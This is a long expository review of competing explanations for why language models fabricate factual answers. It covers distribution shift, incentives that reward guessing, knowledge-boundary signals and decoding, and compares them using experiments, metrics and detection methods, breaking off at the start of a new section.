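# Distribution shift and competing explanations of fabrication in language models

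## What fabrication is and what the four explanations predict

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Such models run chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, and people constantly ask them factual questions. When a model has no correct answer to give, it can write that it has none, or it can write something specific and false in the same confident tone it uses for everything else.

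In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none replied that it did not know.

Researchers disagree about why language models fabricate. Some think it happens when a question is too different from the text the model learned from. Others attribute it to training that rewards guessing, a faulty internal record of what the model knows, or randomness in how the software picks words. Testing these explanations against one another requires defined terms and a way to count fabrications.

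### Fabrication, abstention and the older words

Fabrication means a specific false or unsupported statement given as fact. Abstention means a reply that declines to answer for lack of knowledge or information, such as "I don't know". (A refusal to help with something dangerous is a different matter, even when the wording is similar.)

A hedged reply such as "I'm not sure, but perhaps 1931" falls between the two. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) class it as expressed uncertainty, distinct from confident error, because it warns the reader. Much of the field does not make this distinction. Their audit of text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences found that only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Two published "hallucination rates" may therefore count different things.

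"Hallucination" is still the usual word for fabrication, but Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that in psychiatry a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus, and language models have no sensory experiences. They prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for producing a false memory with no intent to deceive. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, add that "confabulation" is more considerate towards people with mental illness, and that healthy people also confabulate when they retell a story. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* limits the likeness to humans to observable behaviour, in that both fill gaps with something coherent, and describes the underlying mechanisms as fundamentally different.

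Researchers have given "confabulation" conflicting technical meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses the word only for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In its example, a model asked what the drug sotorasib targets sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes the wrong one. Kim and colleagues use the word only for errors that no rewording, instruction or decoding setting corrects. They would call the sotorasib error a "semantic illusion" instead, because the model sometimes answers correctly.

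"Fabrication" avoids that clash, but it hints at intent, which readers should ignore. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* proposes another name, but that name builds in one of the competing explanations.

### How a model produces an answer

Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole reply is the product of these steps:

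$$p(w_1 w_2 \ldots w_n) = \prod_i p(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})$$

In pretraining, developers adjust the model over a very large text corpus so that it assigns higher probability to the tokens that came next. This produces a base model, which continues text. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, using rewards or examples of good replies. Horokh and Rizzo (2026) note in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* that one goal of post-training is to reduce fabrication, for instance by having the model express uncertainty.

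Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a model assigns and how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues compare it to weather forecasting, where it rains on about 30% of the days for which a good forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. A calibrated model can still fabricate. If it spreads its probability evenly over fifty possible birth years, it may be perfectly calibrated, but any single year it prints will almost certainly be wrong.

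The model computes those probabilities from the input through dozens of layers. At each layer, it produces a hidden state for each token, a long list of numbers that represents the input. A feature is a direction in the hidden states that corresponds to a recognisable property, such as "this name is familiar". Researchers look for such properties with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from hidden states. They often score the probe by AUROC, which is 0.5 for chance and 1.0 for perfect separation of two classes.

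A successful probe shows that the information is present. It does not show that the model's behaviour depends on it, and for that researchers have to intervene. In steering they strengthen or weaken a feature while the model runs. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, write the operation as

$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

where $x$ is the hidden state, $d$ the feature's direction and $\alpha$ the strength of the push. Ablation removes a component's contribution altogether, to see what depended on it.

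Decoding, the last step, turns next-token probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature makes those probabilities more or less even before the draw. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that temperature does not change what the model has learned.

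### Lacking the answer, and answering anyway

When a model gives a false birth year, we need to explain both why it failed to produce the right year and why it gave a year anyway. Discussions of fabrication often conflate these questions, although a model can lack a fact without fabricating one. Horokh and Rizzo point out that a model whose only reply is "I don't know" never states a falsehood, even though it knows nothing.

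The remedies also differ. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), from Google Research, distinguishes expanding a model's knowledge boundary, by encoding more facts, from improving its awareness of where that boundary lies. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) notes that better calibration can suppress false output without supplying the missing knowledge. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses only why a model answers when its internal state carries signs that it should not, and treats fabrication as a failure of control rather than of knowledge.

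"Lacking the answer" can mean three things. The birth year may never have appeared in the training text. It may have appeared only once, too rarely for the model to learn it. Or the model may have learned it but fail to produce it when the question is worded a certain way. Kim and colleagues propose testing for this last case by asking the same question in about ten paraphrases that add no hints. If the model answers any of them correctly, the knowledge was accessible. Otherwise, it may be absent or merely out of reach, and the model's behaviour alone cannot settle which.

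### Why the error rate misleads

Suppose three models each answer the same 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstentions | Wrong ÷ all questions | Wrong ÷ questions answered | Wrong ÷ (wrong + abstentions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 45 | 5 | 45% | 47% | 90% |
| B | 30 | 14 | 56 | 14% | 32% | 20% |
| C | 86 | 14 | 0 | 14% | 14% | 100% |

B and C have the same error rate, but C never abstains, so it gives a false answer whenever it fails to give a correct one. B fails to answer correctly far more often, on 70 questions, but abstains on 56 of them. The last column shows this difference as the conditional fabrication rate, which is wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus abstentions. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than abstaining, when it fails to give a correct one. The rate is 45 out of 50 for A and 14 out of 70 for B.

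All three denominators are in use. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) reports wrong answers as a share of all questions, which it calls the "hallucination rate", and also as a share of answered questions. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of factual knowledge, uses the same name for a measure very close to the conditional fabrication rate, but its denominator also includes partly correct answers.

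Accuracy is also misleading, since it ranks A well above B. Kalai and colleagues give a real example with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The o4-mini model is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost everything and is wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors.

The conditional fabrication rate also has limitations. A model that abstains on everything scores zero. If B could have answered 20 of its 56 abstentions correctly, all 56 would still count in its favour. The rate excludes lucky guesses because they count as correct, which matters a good deal on multiple-choice tests and very little for birth years. A and B also fail on different questions, so their rates describe behaviour on different material. The rate is best read alongside accuracy.

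### The four explanations

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and the inputs it receives in use. On this explanation, an obscure name is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the training data by some stated measure, and the model extends patterns from well-documented people to someone they do not fit. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, describe plausible falsehoods as the typical result of questions outside the pretraining distribution. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a model that states a precise population for Atlantis.

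*Rewarded guessing.* During pretraining, a model must always predict a next token. Most of the tests developers use to compare models give an abstention zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces fabrications for statistical reasons, even when the training text has no errors, and that this kind of scoring then makes them persist. Astral Codex Ten compares the model to a student who answers every exam question because a blank never earns a point.

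The *faulty knowledge boundary* explanation holds that a model has an internal signal of whether it knows a subject, and that it fabricates when the signal is wrong or too weak to affect the reply. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a version of this in Anthropic's model Claude, where declining to answer is the default and a "known entity" feature turns that default off. A name that the model recognizes but has no facts about can activate the feature.

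*Decoding.* Sampling sometimes selects an improbable token, and the rest of the reply then has to follow from it. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) ties higher temperature to a higher risk of fabrication, because a flatter distribution makes improbable tokens more likely to be selected. *REAL Sampling* (2024) calls decoding methods "major sources" of fabrication.

### One question, four changes

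When asked for the birth year of a minor botanist whom the training text barely mentions, an assistant usually gives a false year. This example assumes ordinary sampling and a prompt that doesn't mention scoring. The table shows what should happen to such fabrications if each explanation alone fully accounted for them.

| Explanation | A famous name replaces the obscure one | The prompt announces a penalty for wrong answers | Researchers turn the familiarity feature up or down | Decoding becomes greedy |
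|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | Fewer: the input now resembles the training data | Little change: the name is as unfamiliar as before | No prediction, unless the feature measures distance from the training data | Little change: a false year still comes out, now the same one each time |
| Rewarded guessing | Fewer: the fact recurs in the training text, so the model need not guess | Fewer: abstentions rise with the size of the penalty | No prediction, unless training acts through this feature | Little change: guessing is the model's preferred reply |
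| Faulty knowledge boundary | Fewer, except where the name is familiar and the fact is missing | Little change if the signal is wrong; some improvement if it is right but too weak | Up: more fabrications. Down: more abstentions, even about famous people | Little change: the signal acts before decoding |
| Decoding | Fewer: one year holds nearly all the probability, so sampling rarely misses it | No change, unless the wording shifts the probabilities | No change, unless the push shifts the probabilities | Far fewer: the most probable reply is the true year or an abstention |

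Replacing an obscure name with a famous one is a poor way to distinguish the four explanations, because they all predict less fabrication for the famous name. Fame increases the amount of training text, the repetition of the fact, the strength of the familiarity signal and the sharpness of the probabilities together. An experiment that finds more fabrication about obscure people is therefore compatible with all four explanations, and it favours distribution shift only if it isolates the effect of distance from the training data.

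Announcing a penalty for wrong answers is a more informative test. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 75%. A guess at a birth year is far below that when the model's probability is spread thinly over many years. More abstention under such a rule would support the rewarded-guessing explanation. No change would be weaker evidence against it, since training could have made guessing a fixed habit that a line in the prompt does not undo.

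Steering bears most directly on the knowledge boundary, but strong enough steering in any direction may disturb a model's replies. Ferrando and colleagues therefore steer with randomly chosen features as a comparison.

Greedy decoding can make fabrication more or less common. Suppose the model gives 70% probability to a first token that opens an answer and 30% to one that opens "I don't know". The model then abstains in about three runs out of ten under sampling but never under greedy decoding, so switching to greedy decoding makes fabrication more common. If the probabilities are reversed, the model always abstains under greedy decoding. The decoding explanation therefore requires a model that already favours the truth or abstention, with sampling sometimes selecting something else.

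### Where the explanations fit together and where they conflict

Several of the four explanations could be true at once. Distribution shift might determine which questions a model cannot answer, while post-training determines how it responds to them. Kang and colleagues propose something close to this. They suggest that on unfamiliar questions a model falls back on the kind of reply that went with unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning (their term for the further training after pretraining), so the fallback could be a made-up answer or "I don't know". Rewarded guessing and a faulty boundary are also compatible, because the first concerns how a model was trained and the second concerns the mechanism that training produced. Scoring that favours guesses might cause fabrication by weakening the default to decline. In that case, a steering experiment that confirmed the boundary explanation would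 not count against rewarded guessing.

Some of the explanations do conflict, though. Kalai and colleagues derive fabrication in a setting where test questions come from the same distribution as training questions, so there is no shift by construction. A defender of distribution shift can reply that a name that never appeared in training is out of distribution even when the type of question is familiar. That reply is fair, but it makes the explanation depend on how researchers measure distance from the training distribution. If they choose the measure after seeing which answers were false, the explanation predicts nothing.

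The explanations disagree most sharply about whether a model has any internal signal of its own ignorance. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that it has none and says that a language model cannot distinguish a thin statistical pattern from missing information. On this view, abstention is a learned phrase that the model produces when the context resembles earlier cues for it. Telling the model that wrong answers are penalized might then still make it abstain more, but it should do so on known and unknown subjects alike, and no probe should be able to tell the two apart before it answers. The boundary explanation requires an internal signal of ignorance. Rewarded guessing also requires one if a stated penalty is to make a model abstain mainly where it would have been wrong.

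Even those who accept that the signal exists disagree about how accurate it is. Astral Codex Ten describes a fabrication as the model's best guess, made while its estimated chance of being right is very low. If that is correct, better incentives could remove most fabrications without teaching the model new facts. But if a familiar name has triggered the wrong signal, the model has no low estimate to act on, and changing the reward for abstaining will not by itself create one. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* conjectures that models may be unable to distinguish perfectly between their correct answers and their errors. In that case, any confidence threshold strict enough to stop the fabrications will also suppress some correct answers.

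## How unfamiliar input could produce fabrication

Pretraining adjusts a model's predictions only on the text in its corpus, and its behavior on any other input is a by-product of those adjustments. When an input is very different from the corpus, the model can still write a fluent sentence, because grammar and the usual form of an answer recur across billions of other sentences. But nothing in training corrected the name or date it puts into that sentence. The model also has to learn when to reply "I don't know", and that lesson may not extend to unfamiliar input. The distribution-shift explanation therefore explains why fabrications are both fluent and false without assuming that training rewarded the model for guessing when it is uncertain.

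*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gives the idea a mathematical form. In its picture, a model moves towards an answer from regions of its internal space that the training data supports well. On the way it may cross regions with little support, where its behaviour becomes unstable. The resulting error on an input $z$ is

$$\ell(z) = \lVert P(\cdot \mid z) - P_\star(\cdot \mid z)\rVert_{TV}$$

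where $P$ is the model's distribution over replies, $P_\star$ is the ideal one, and the bars stand for total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two assign to any set of replies. This error is large whenever the model's predictions are badly wrong, for whatever reason. To show that thin training data was the reason, researchers need a separate measure of how far the input lies from that data, and the right measure depends on what is unfamiliar about the input.

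### Unfamiliar wording, rare subjects and untrained abstention

Sometimes the wording or the task is unlike the training text even though the subject is well known, as in a familiar riddle with one detail changed. Researchers can measure this by recording a model's hidden states on a sample of training text and calculating how far the hidden state for a new question lies from them. This measure is imperfect because hidden states may also carry information about whether the model has learned the answer, so a question could score as distant because its wording is odd or because the model hasn't learned the answer.

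In other cases the subject, like the minor botanist, is rare in the training text or missing from it. The natural way to measure this is to count the documents that mention the botanist or, better, those that give the birth year. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses a count of this kind, the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples that state a fact found only once in the training data. A count is the cleanest measure available because it doesn't depend on anything inside the model, but it requires access to the corpus, which developers often keep private.

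A model may also have learned to abstain, but only on other kinds of question. A model taught to decline arithmetic problems with a missing number might still answer history questions that rest on a false premise. The relevant difference is between the post-training questions and the test questions. For example, *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) trains small Qwen3 models on a single unanswerable maths problem, then tests them on 320 in-distribution maths items and 424 out-of-distribution items from other datasets. Some of the out-of-distribution items are also about mathematics, so "out-of-distribution" here means a different source, not necessarily a different subject.

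Abstention seems to vary a great deal with the kind of question. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested models on 20 datasets of questions that they should decline, and found that larger models were hardly better on average. More accurate models abstained more on maths problems with missing information, but less on questions about events after their training data ended. One would expect this if models learn to abstain separately for each kind of question, but it could also mean that a missing number is easier to notice than an out-of-date fact.

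There is also evidence of a more general mechanism. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a direction in the hidden states, derived only from question-answering benchmarks, that also controls abstention elsewhere. Strengthening it raised abstention from between 0% and 44% to between 88% and 98% on subjective questions, ambiguous questions and questions about recent facts. So the mechanism for abstaining carries over to new kinds of question, but the ability to recognize when a question calls for it may not. Strengthening the direction also made models decline small talk in 64% to 90% of cases, which suggests that it represents withholding in general rather than ignorance.

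Because "unfamiliar" can mean three different things, the explanation is too easy to fit to any false answer. Suppose a model gives a false birth year for Marie Curie. She is famous, but the wording of the question may have been odd. If the wording was plain, post-training may not have covered abstention on questions of that sort. Anyone who looks for an unfamiliar element after seeing the false answer will find one, and will have no reason to look for one in the strange questions that the model answered correctly. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a measure of unfamiliarity first, scoring every question by it, and only then checking which questions led to fabrications. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that take both images and text, warns against equating out-of-distribution input with hallucination, because such input does not always cause hallucination and hallucination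 has other causes.

### The translation experiments

In an early test on machine translation, Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019) defined the distribution shift beforehand. For *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, they trained a neural network to translate German into English using only medical text, about 1.1 million sentence pairs, then tested it on more medical text and on four other domains: software, law, the Koran and film subtitles. Given a German sentence meaning "But be subtle about it", the system wrote that pharmacokinetic parameters "are not significantly affected in patients with renal impairment".

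One of the researchers judged a random sample of 100 sentence pairs per domain without knowing which system had produced each translation. A translation counted as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but did not convey the content of the source. The neural system hallucinated in 2% of medical sentences and 35% of sentences from the other domains. Müller and colleagues suggest that when the internal representation of a source sentence falls outside the training distribution, the network can in effect ignore it and act as a language model of the English it was trained on, which here was medical text.

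This is probably the best evidence for distribution shift as a cause of fabrication, but the same experiment shows that shift alone is not enough to cause it. The experiment included an older kind of system, which translates by combining stored phrases and has an explicit mechanism for covering the whole source sentence. This system also translated unfamiliar domains badly, but its hallucination rate rose only from 1% to 4%, and its failures tended to be broken English. On the Koran, only 2% of its translations were fluent, compared with 36% for the neural system.

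The share of test words that never appeared in training, the simplest corpus count, also predicted the damage poorly. It was about 20% for the software test and 19% for the Koran test, yet the neural system scored 17.1 on software and 1.1 on the Koran on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a reference translation. When the researchers trained a neural system on all five domains, the average score on the four non-medical ones rose from 11.7 to 35.4, and they concluded that those texts were not inherently harder. But that system still scored only 15.9 on the Koran, against 61.4 on medical text, so part of the gap may come from the texts themselves.

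Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, found the same contrast in new systems, with hallucinations in 33% to 35% of out-of-domain translations and 1% to 2% of in-domain ones. They then continued training with an objective that scores whole translations. This reduces exposure bias, the mismatch between learning from correct text and generating from the system's own output. The out-of-domain rate fell to between 26% and 29%, although the test sentences were just as unfamiliar to the system. The training method therefore affects how often a system fabricates under a given shift.

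These results are also difficult to apply to chatbots because a translation system has to translate whatever it receives, and its training pairs contain no examples of declining to translate. The experiments show that shift can turn correct output into fluent nonsense, but they can't tell us whether shift makes a model fabricate when it could have abstained.

### Feathers, lead and the surgeon

Distribution shift remains a common explanation for fabrication in large language models, though researchers disagree about how much it explains. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), for instance, connects hallucination to models' frequent failure to detect that an input is out of distribution, which leads to overconfident predictions.

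Kalai and colleagues treat distribution shift as one factor among several, alongside errors in the training text, problems that are too hard to compute, and models that are a poor fit for the task. Their example is the question "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which they suggest may be unlikely in the training data and may cause some models to answer incorrectly. They don't report how often the question appears, and because it is a well-known trick, a large corpus might contain it many times. A model could just as well answer incorrectly because lead and heaviness so often appear together.

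Kalai and colleagues are more careful with a second example. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The question is odd enough to count as out-of-distribution, but DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step, spells the word out and counts correctly. Kalai and colleagues assume the two models had similar training data, in which case unfamiliarity can't be the main difference between them. They put more weight on V3 reading text in tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of single letters.

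The writer Alberto Romero makes distribution shift central in *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, his review of the same paper in The Algorithmic Bridge. His example is an altered riddle. In the original, a father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon who sees the injured boy says, "he is my son". The surgeon is the boy's mother. In the altered version, the mother dies, so the surgeon is the father, yet models have answered that the surgeon is the boy's other mother. Romero thinks they make this mistake because they have seen the original many times but never the altered version.

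The riddle shows a model failing on a new input, but it is a poor example of an input far from the training data. Nearly every word matches a familiar text, and its hidden states might well be close to those of the original. The model fails by giving the original's answer, even though it has everything it needs to solve the new riddle and so has no reason to abstain. A question about a birth year the model never learned is different, because there is no original answer to repeat and abstaining would be right.

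Romero also argues, more generally, that rewarding models for saying "I don't know" will achieve little, because a model facing something truly new "can't know you don't know what you don't know". This assumes that a model must detect its ignorance before it can behave cautiously, but two papers led by the computer scientist Katie Kang suggest that it may not have to.

### How predictions revert to a default

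A common belief in machine learning was that neural networks behave erratically on out-of-distribution input, often with great confidence. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found something more orderly. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended towards a single constant value, close to the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input at all. They call this the optimal constant solution:

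$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ are the correct answers in the training data and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, the penalty that training is designed to reduce. For a network that sorts images into ten equally common classes, the optimal constant solution gives each class a probability of 10%.

The researchers tested this on eight datasets, mostly of images, with three kinds of loss. To measure shift, they trained a simple classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. It scores 0.5 when the two are indistinguishable and 1 when it separates them perfectly. As this score rose, the network's predictions moved closer to the constant. A test of the explanation needs a measure of shift that doesn't depend on whether the network's answers were right, and this score meets that requirement. The only text dataset, of Amazon reviews,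 is weaker evidence because they increased the shift by keeping only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified.

They also traced a mechanism through the layers of a trained network, each of which multiplies its input by learned weights and adds learned constants. The hidden states of familiar inputs line up with those weights, so the signal stays strong from layer to layer. Unfamiliar inputs line up less well, and their signal shrinks through the later layers. Eventually the constants dominate, and the output they produce on their own happens to be close to the optimal constant solution.

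What the network does on unfamiliar input then depends on what the constant is. In one experiment the researchers awarded 1 point for a correct image label, took away 4 for a wrong one and gave 0 for abstaining. They trained a network to predict the points that each choice would earn. Averaged over ten classes, any given label earns

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$$

so the best choice without seeing the image is to abstain. As the researchers added noise to the images, the network abstained more and more often. An ordinary classifier, whose training included no such option, never abstained. The first network became cautious without any separate step for detecting that an image was strange.

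Networks tend to revert to the constant, but there are known exceptions. When researchers altered images to fool a network, its predictions moved further from the constant. One kind of noise had the same effect on a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. The network predicted higher ages, possibly because it treated the rough texture as wrinkles. If so, the unfamiliar input resembled a familiar cue, much as the altered riddle resembles the original.

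### How fine-tuning sets the default

In a network trained from scratch, the default reflects all the answers in the training data. The 2024 paper by Kang and colleagues argues that in a pretrained language model it comes from a much smaller set, the fine-tuning examples that the model finds unfamiliar. Fine-tuning rewards the model for matching a target reply. On a familiar question, the hidden states already link the question to its answer, and training can build on that link. On an unfamiliar one there is no link to build on. The model can still reduce its loss by learning what kind of reply tends to go with unfamiliar questions. The researchers call this a "blind guess", and it is the one spread of replies that does best across all those questions at once:

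$$g = \arg\min_{q} \sum_{i \in U} \mathcal{L}(q, s_i)$$

Here $U$ is the set of unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, $s_i$ is the target reply or reward for example $i$, and $q$ is any distribution over replies that does not depend on the question. The resulting guess $g$ is therefore the same for every question. The hypothesis is that the model will default to $g$ whenever a later question is unfamiliar.

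To test this, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, several times, changing only how they treated the unfamiliar examples. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, one version of the training data had correct answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, the answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. Both models did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second's approached half B and half C.

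In the experiment with TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, one model learned to give the true answer to every question, including those that the pretrained model couldn't answer. A second learned to reply "I don't know" to the unfamiliar questions. A third learned from just as many "I don't know" replies, but they were assigned regardless of whether the question was familiar. As test questions became less familiar, the first model gave more wrong answers and the second abstained more often, while the third model's mix of replies stayed the same. So for a model to abstain more on unfamiliar questions, its training has to pair abstentions with questions it can't answer.

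Reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards instead of target replies, gave the same pattern. Under one scheme a correct answer earned 2 points, while a wrong answer and an abstention each cost 3. If $p$ is the chance of being right, a guess earns on average

$$2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3$$

which is better than −3 for any $p$ above zero, so the best default is to guess. Under the other scheme abstaining cost nothing, and a guess paid off only when $p$ exceeded 60%. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time and loses 1.75 points on average, so the best default is to abstain. On unfamiliar questions the first model guessed and the second abstained.

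For longer texts on unfamiliar subjects, the useful default is to write less. The researchers trained models to write biographies and plot summaries, using a second model to score how factual each text was. They built one version of the scorer to give low scores to material it did not know. With ordinary fine-tuning, 47% of statements in the biographies and 45% in the plot summaries were true. With this version of the scorer, the figures were 64% and 80%. The ordinary model described a small yellow dog and its owner when asked about *Sam and Friends*, an obscure puppet programme. The model trained with the scorer wrote only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets.

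These results largely answer Romero. A model can abstain on a new question without recognising it as new, provided that its predictions drift towards abstention when nothing else determines them. The results also support the view that distribution shift determines when a model falls back on a default, while training determines what the default is. Unfamiliarity alone cannot predict fabrication, since one model answered the same unfamiliar question falsely and another answered "I don't know".

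Later work supports the part about training. *Abstain-R1* (2026) found that larger models and standard post-training do not automatically produce reliable abstention on unanswerable questions, but that training aimed at abstention helps. Such training can also make a model decline questions it could have answered. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer using retrieved documents, tested a small model before and after fine-tuning for abstention. The share of unanswerable questions it declined rose from 36% to 89%, but afterwards it attempted only 44% of the answerable ones. Before fine-tuning, it had correctly answered 43% of the questions it later wrongly declined.

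The evidence for the part about distribution shift is weaker. In the 2024 paper, Kang and colleagues measured a question's unfamiliarity by how badly the pretrained model answered it, not by how far the question lay from the pretraining text. On TriviaQA, they drew 12 answers to each question from the model and counted the wrong ones. A question can score as unfamiliar because its subject is rare, because its wording is confusing, or because the model never learned a fact that it saw many times. The experiment shows that a model falls back on its default when it lacks the answer, but leaves open whether it lacks the answer because the question is far from the training data. Kang and colleagues add that their account covers questions that are entirely unfamiliar, while many real ones are partly familiar.

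### What models without an abstention default fall back on

A pretrained model with no fine-tuning has no such examples to set its default, but it still has to write something when it runs out of facts. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) describe three fallbacks: repeating earlier text word for word, producing "degenerate" text that rephrases or follows a mechanical pattern, and hallucinating. In their main test, they asked models to complete lists that called for more items than there were correct answers, such as 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five.

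More capable models repeated themselves less and fabricated more. Small models in the Pythia family, an open series that shares the same training data, mostly repeated themselves, while larger ones gave more correct items and more false ones. The same change appeared during the training of a single model. After two to four billion tokens it mainly repeated facts, and with further training it produced more correct facts and more invented ones. Models with instruction tuning, a form of post-training, also repeated themselves less and hallucinated more than their pretrained counterparts.

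Within a single list, the order was reversed. A model typically gave correct items first, then false ones, and finally began to repeat itself. For every pairing of model and dataset, the chance of so regular a pattern in randomly ordered lists was below one in a hundred million. Plausible invention seems to be a harder fallback than repetition because it requires a model to have learned what a reasonable answer looks like. This helps explain why more pretraining can make a model both more knowledgeable and more prone to fabricate.

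These fabrications are hard to attribute to rare subjects, because Ivgi and colleagues chose list questions about facts that appear very frequently on the web. The strangeness of asking for 25 Olympic colours doesn't seem to explain them either, since the same trends appeared when the prompt gave no number. Other researchers had found that strange inputs can make models recite training text word for word. Ivgi and colleagues looked for such recitation and found none, and they suspect that it results from out-of-distribution input rather than uncertainty about facts.

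Prompting changed the fallback only in some models. When the prompt asked for facts the model was sure of, or showed examples of stopping, Pythia and OLMo models abstained only slightly more. Llama 2 and Llama 3 often stopped and moved to another topic, although the share of invented facts still grew with model size. These models are now old, and the researchers acknowledge that further post-training might teach a model not to hallucinate. That would fit the TriviaQA experiments, in which fine-tuning led models to abstain instead of inventing answers.

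### Detecting fabrications as out-of-distribution input

If fabrications come from unfamiliar input, a method that detects such input should catch them. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, adapted two such methods from image classification. They treat choosing the next token as a classification problem in which every token in the vocabulary is a class. The model's last layer has a list of weights $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$ for each token $c$. It gives the token a score of $w_c^\top z + b_c$, where $z$ is the current hidden state. The token with the highest score, $\hat{c}$, is the most probable.

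One method, called NCI, checks how closely the hidden state points in the direction of the top token:

$$s_{\text{NCI}} = \cos(w_{\hat{c}},\, z - \mu)\,\lVert w_{\hat{c}} \rVert$$

where $\mu$ is an estimate of the average hidden state in training. The other, fDBD, estimates how far the hidden state would have to move before another token $c$ overtook the top one:

$$\tilde{D}(z, c) = \frac{\lvert (w_{\hat{c}} - w_c)^\top z + (b_{\hat{c}} - b_c) \rvert}{\lVert w_{\hat{c}} - w_c \rVert}$$

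It divides this distance by the length of $z - \mu$, then averages over the alternative tokens. Both methods then average over all the steps of the reply and flag the reply as a likely hallucination if the result is low. Neither needs extra training or more than one reply.

The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on one set of common-sense questions and two sets of maths problems. Perplexity, a standard baseline, measures how improbable the model's reply was under its own predictions.

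| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K (maths) | AQuA (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Probability of the top token | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| NCI | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| fDBD | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The new methods do better than perplexity on all three sets, but by less than 0.07 each time. The gain is still useful because the methods add almost no computing time, though a detector with an AUROC of 0.68 still makes many mistakes. Liu and colleagues note that the advantage can shrink on TriviaQA, where answers are only a few tokens long, as a botanist's birth year would be.

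The detection results don't show that the errors happened because the input was out-of-distribution. Only $\mu$ in either formula refers to the training data, and nobody can compute it over the full corpus of a large model. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* tests two substitutes for it in NCI. An average taken from the CommonsenseQA training questions gave an AUROC of 0.628, slightly below perplexity. A formula that uses only the model's weights, and for this model sets $\mu$ to zero, gave 0.661. The true average over the pretraining corpus might do better than either, but the version that scored higher doesn't measure distance from any training text. It measures how strongly the model prefers one token to the others. The paper's plain-language summary describes it as "tracking uncertainty in the model's next-word predictions".

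A model can be uncertain for many reasons. If it spreads its probability over fifty possible birth years, its hidden state will lie close to the boundaries between tokens, whether the question is unfamiliar or ordinary. The rewarded-guessing explanation predicts the same signal, because a guess is an answer the model has little basis for. Since Liu and colleagues count every incorrect answer as a hallucination, some of what they detect must be arithmetic errors.

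The tests also leave out abstention. For TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the researchers removed the usual prompt's only example of declining to comment. That is reasonable when the aim is to detect wrong answers, but it means the results cannot show why a model answers when it could have abstained. A causal test would have to vary how unfamiliar the questions are while holding constant what the model has learned, for instance by asking about the same well-known facts in ordinary and unusual wording. It would also have to count both false answers and abstentions.

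## Tests with rare and invented subjects

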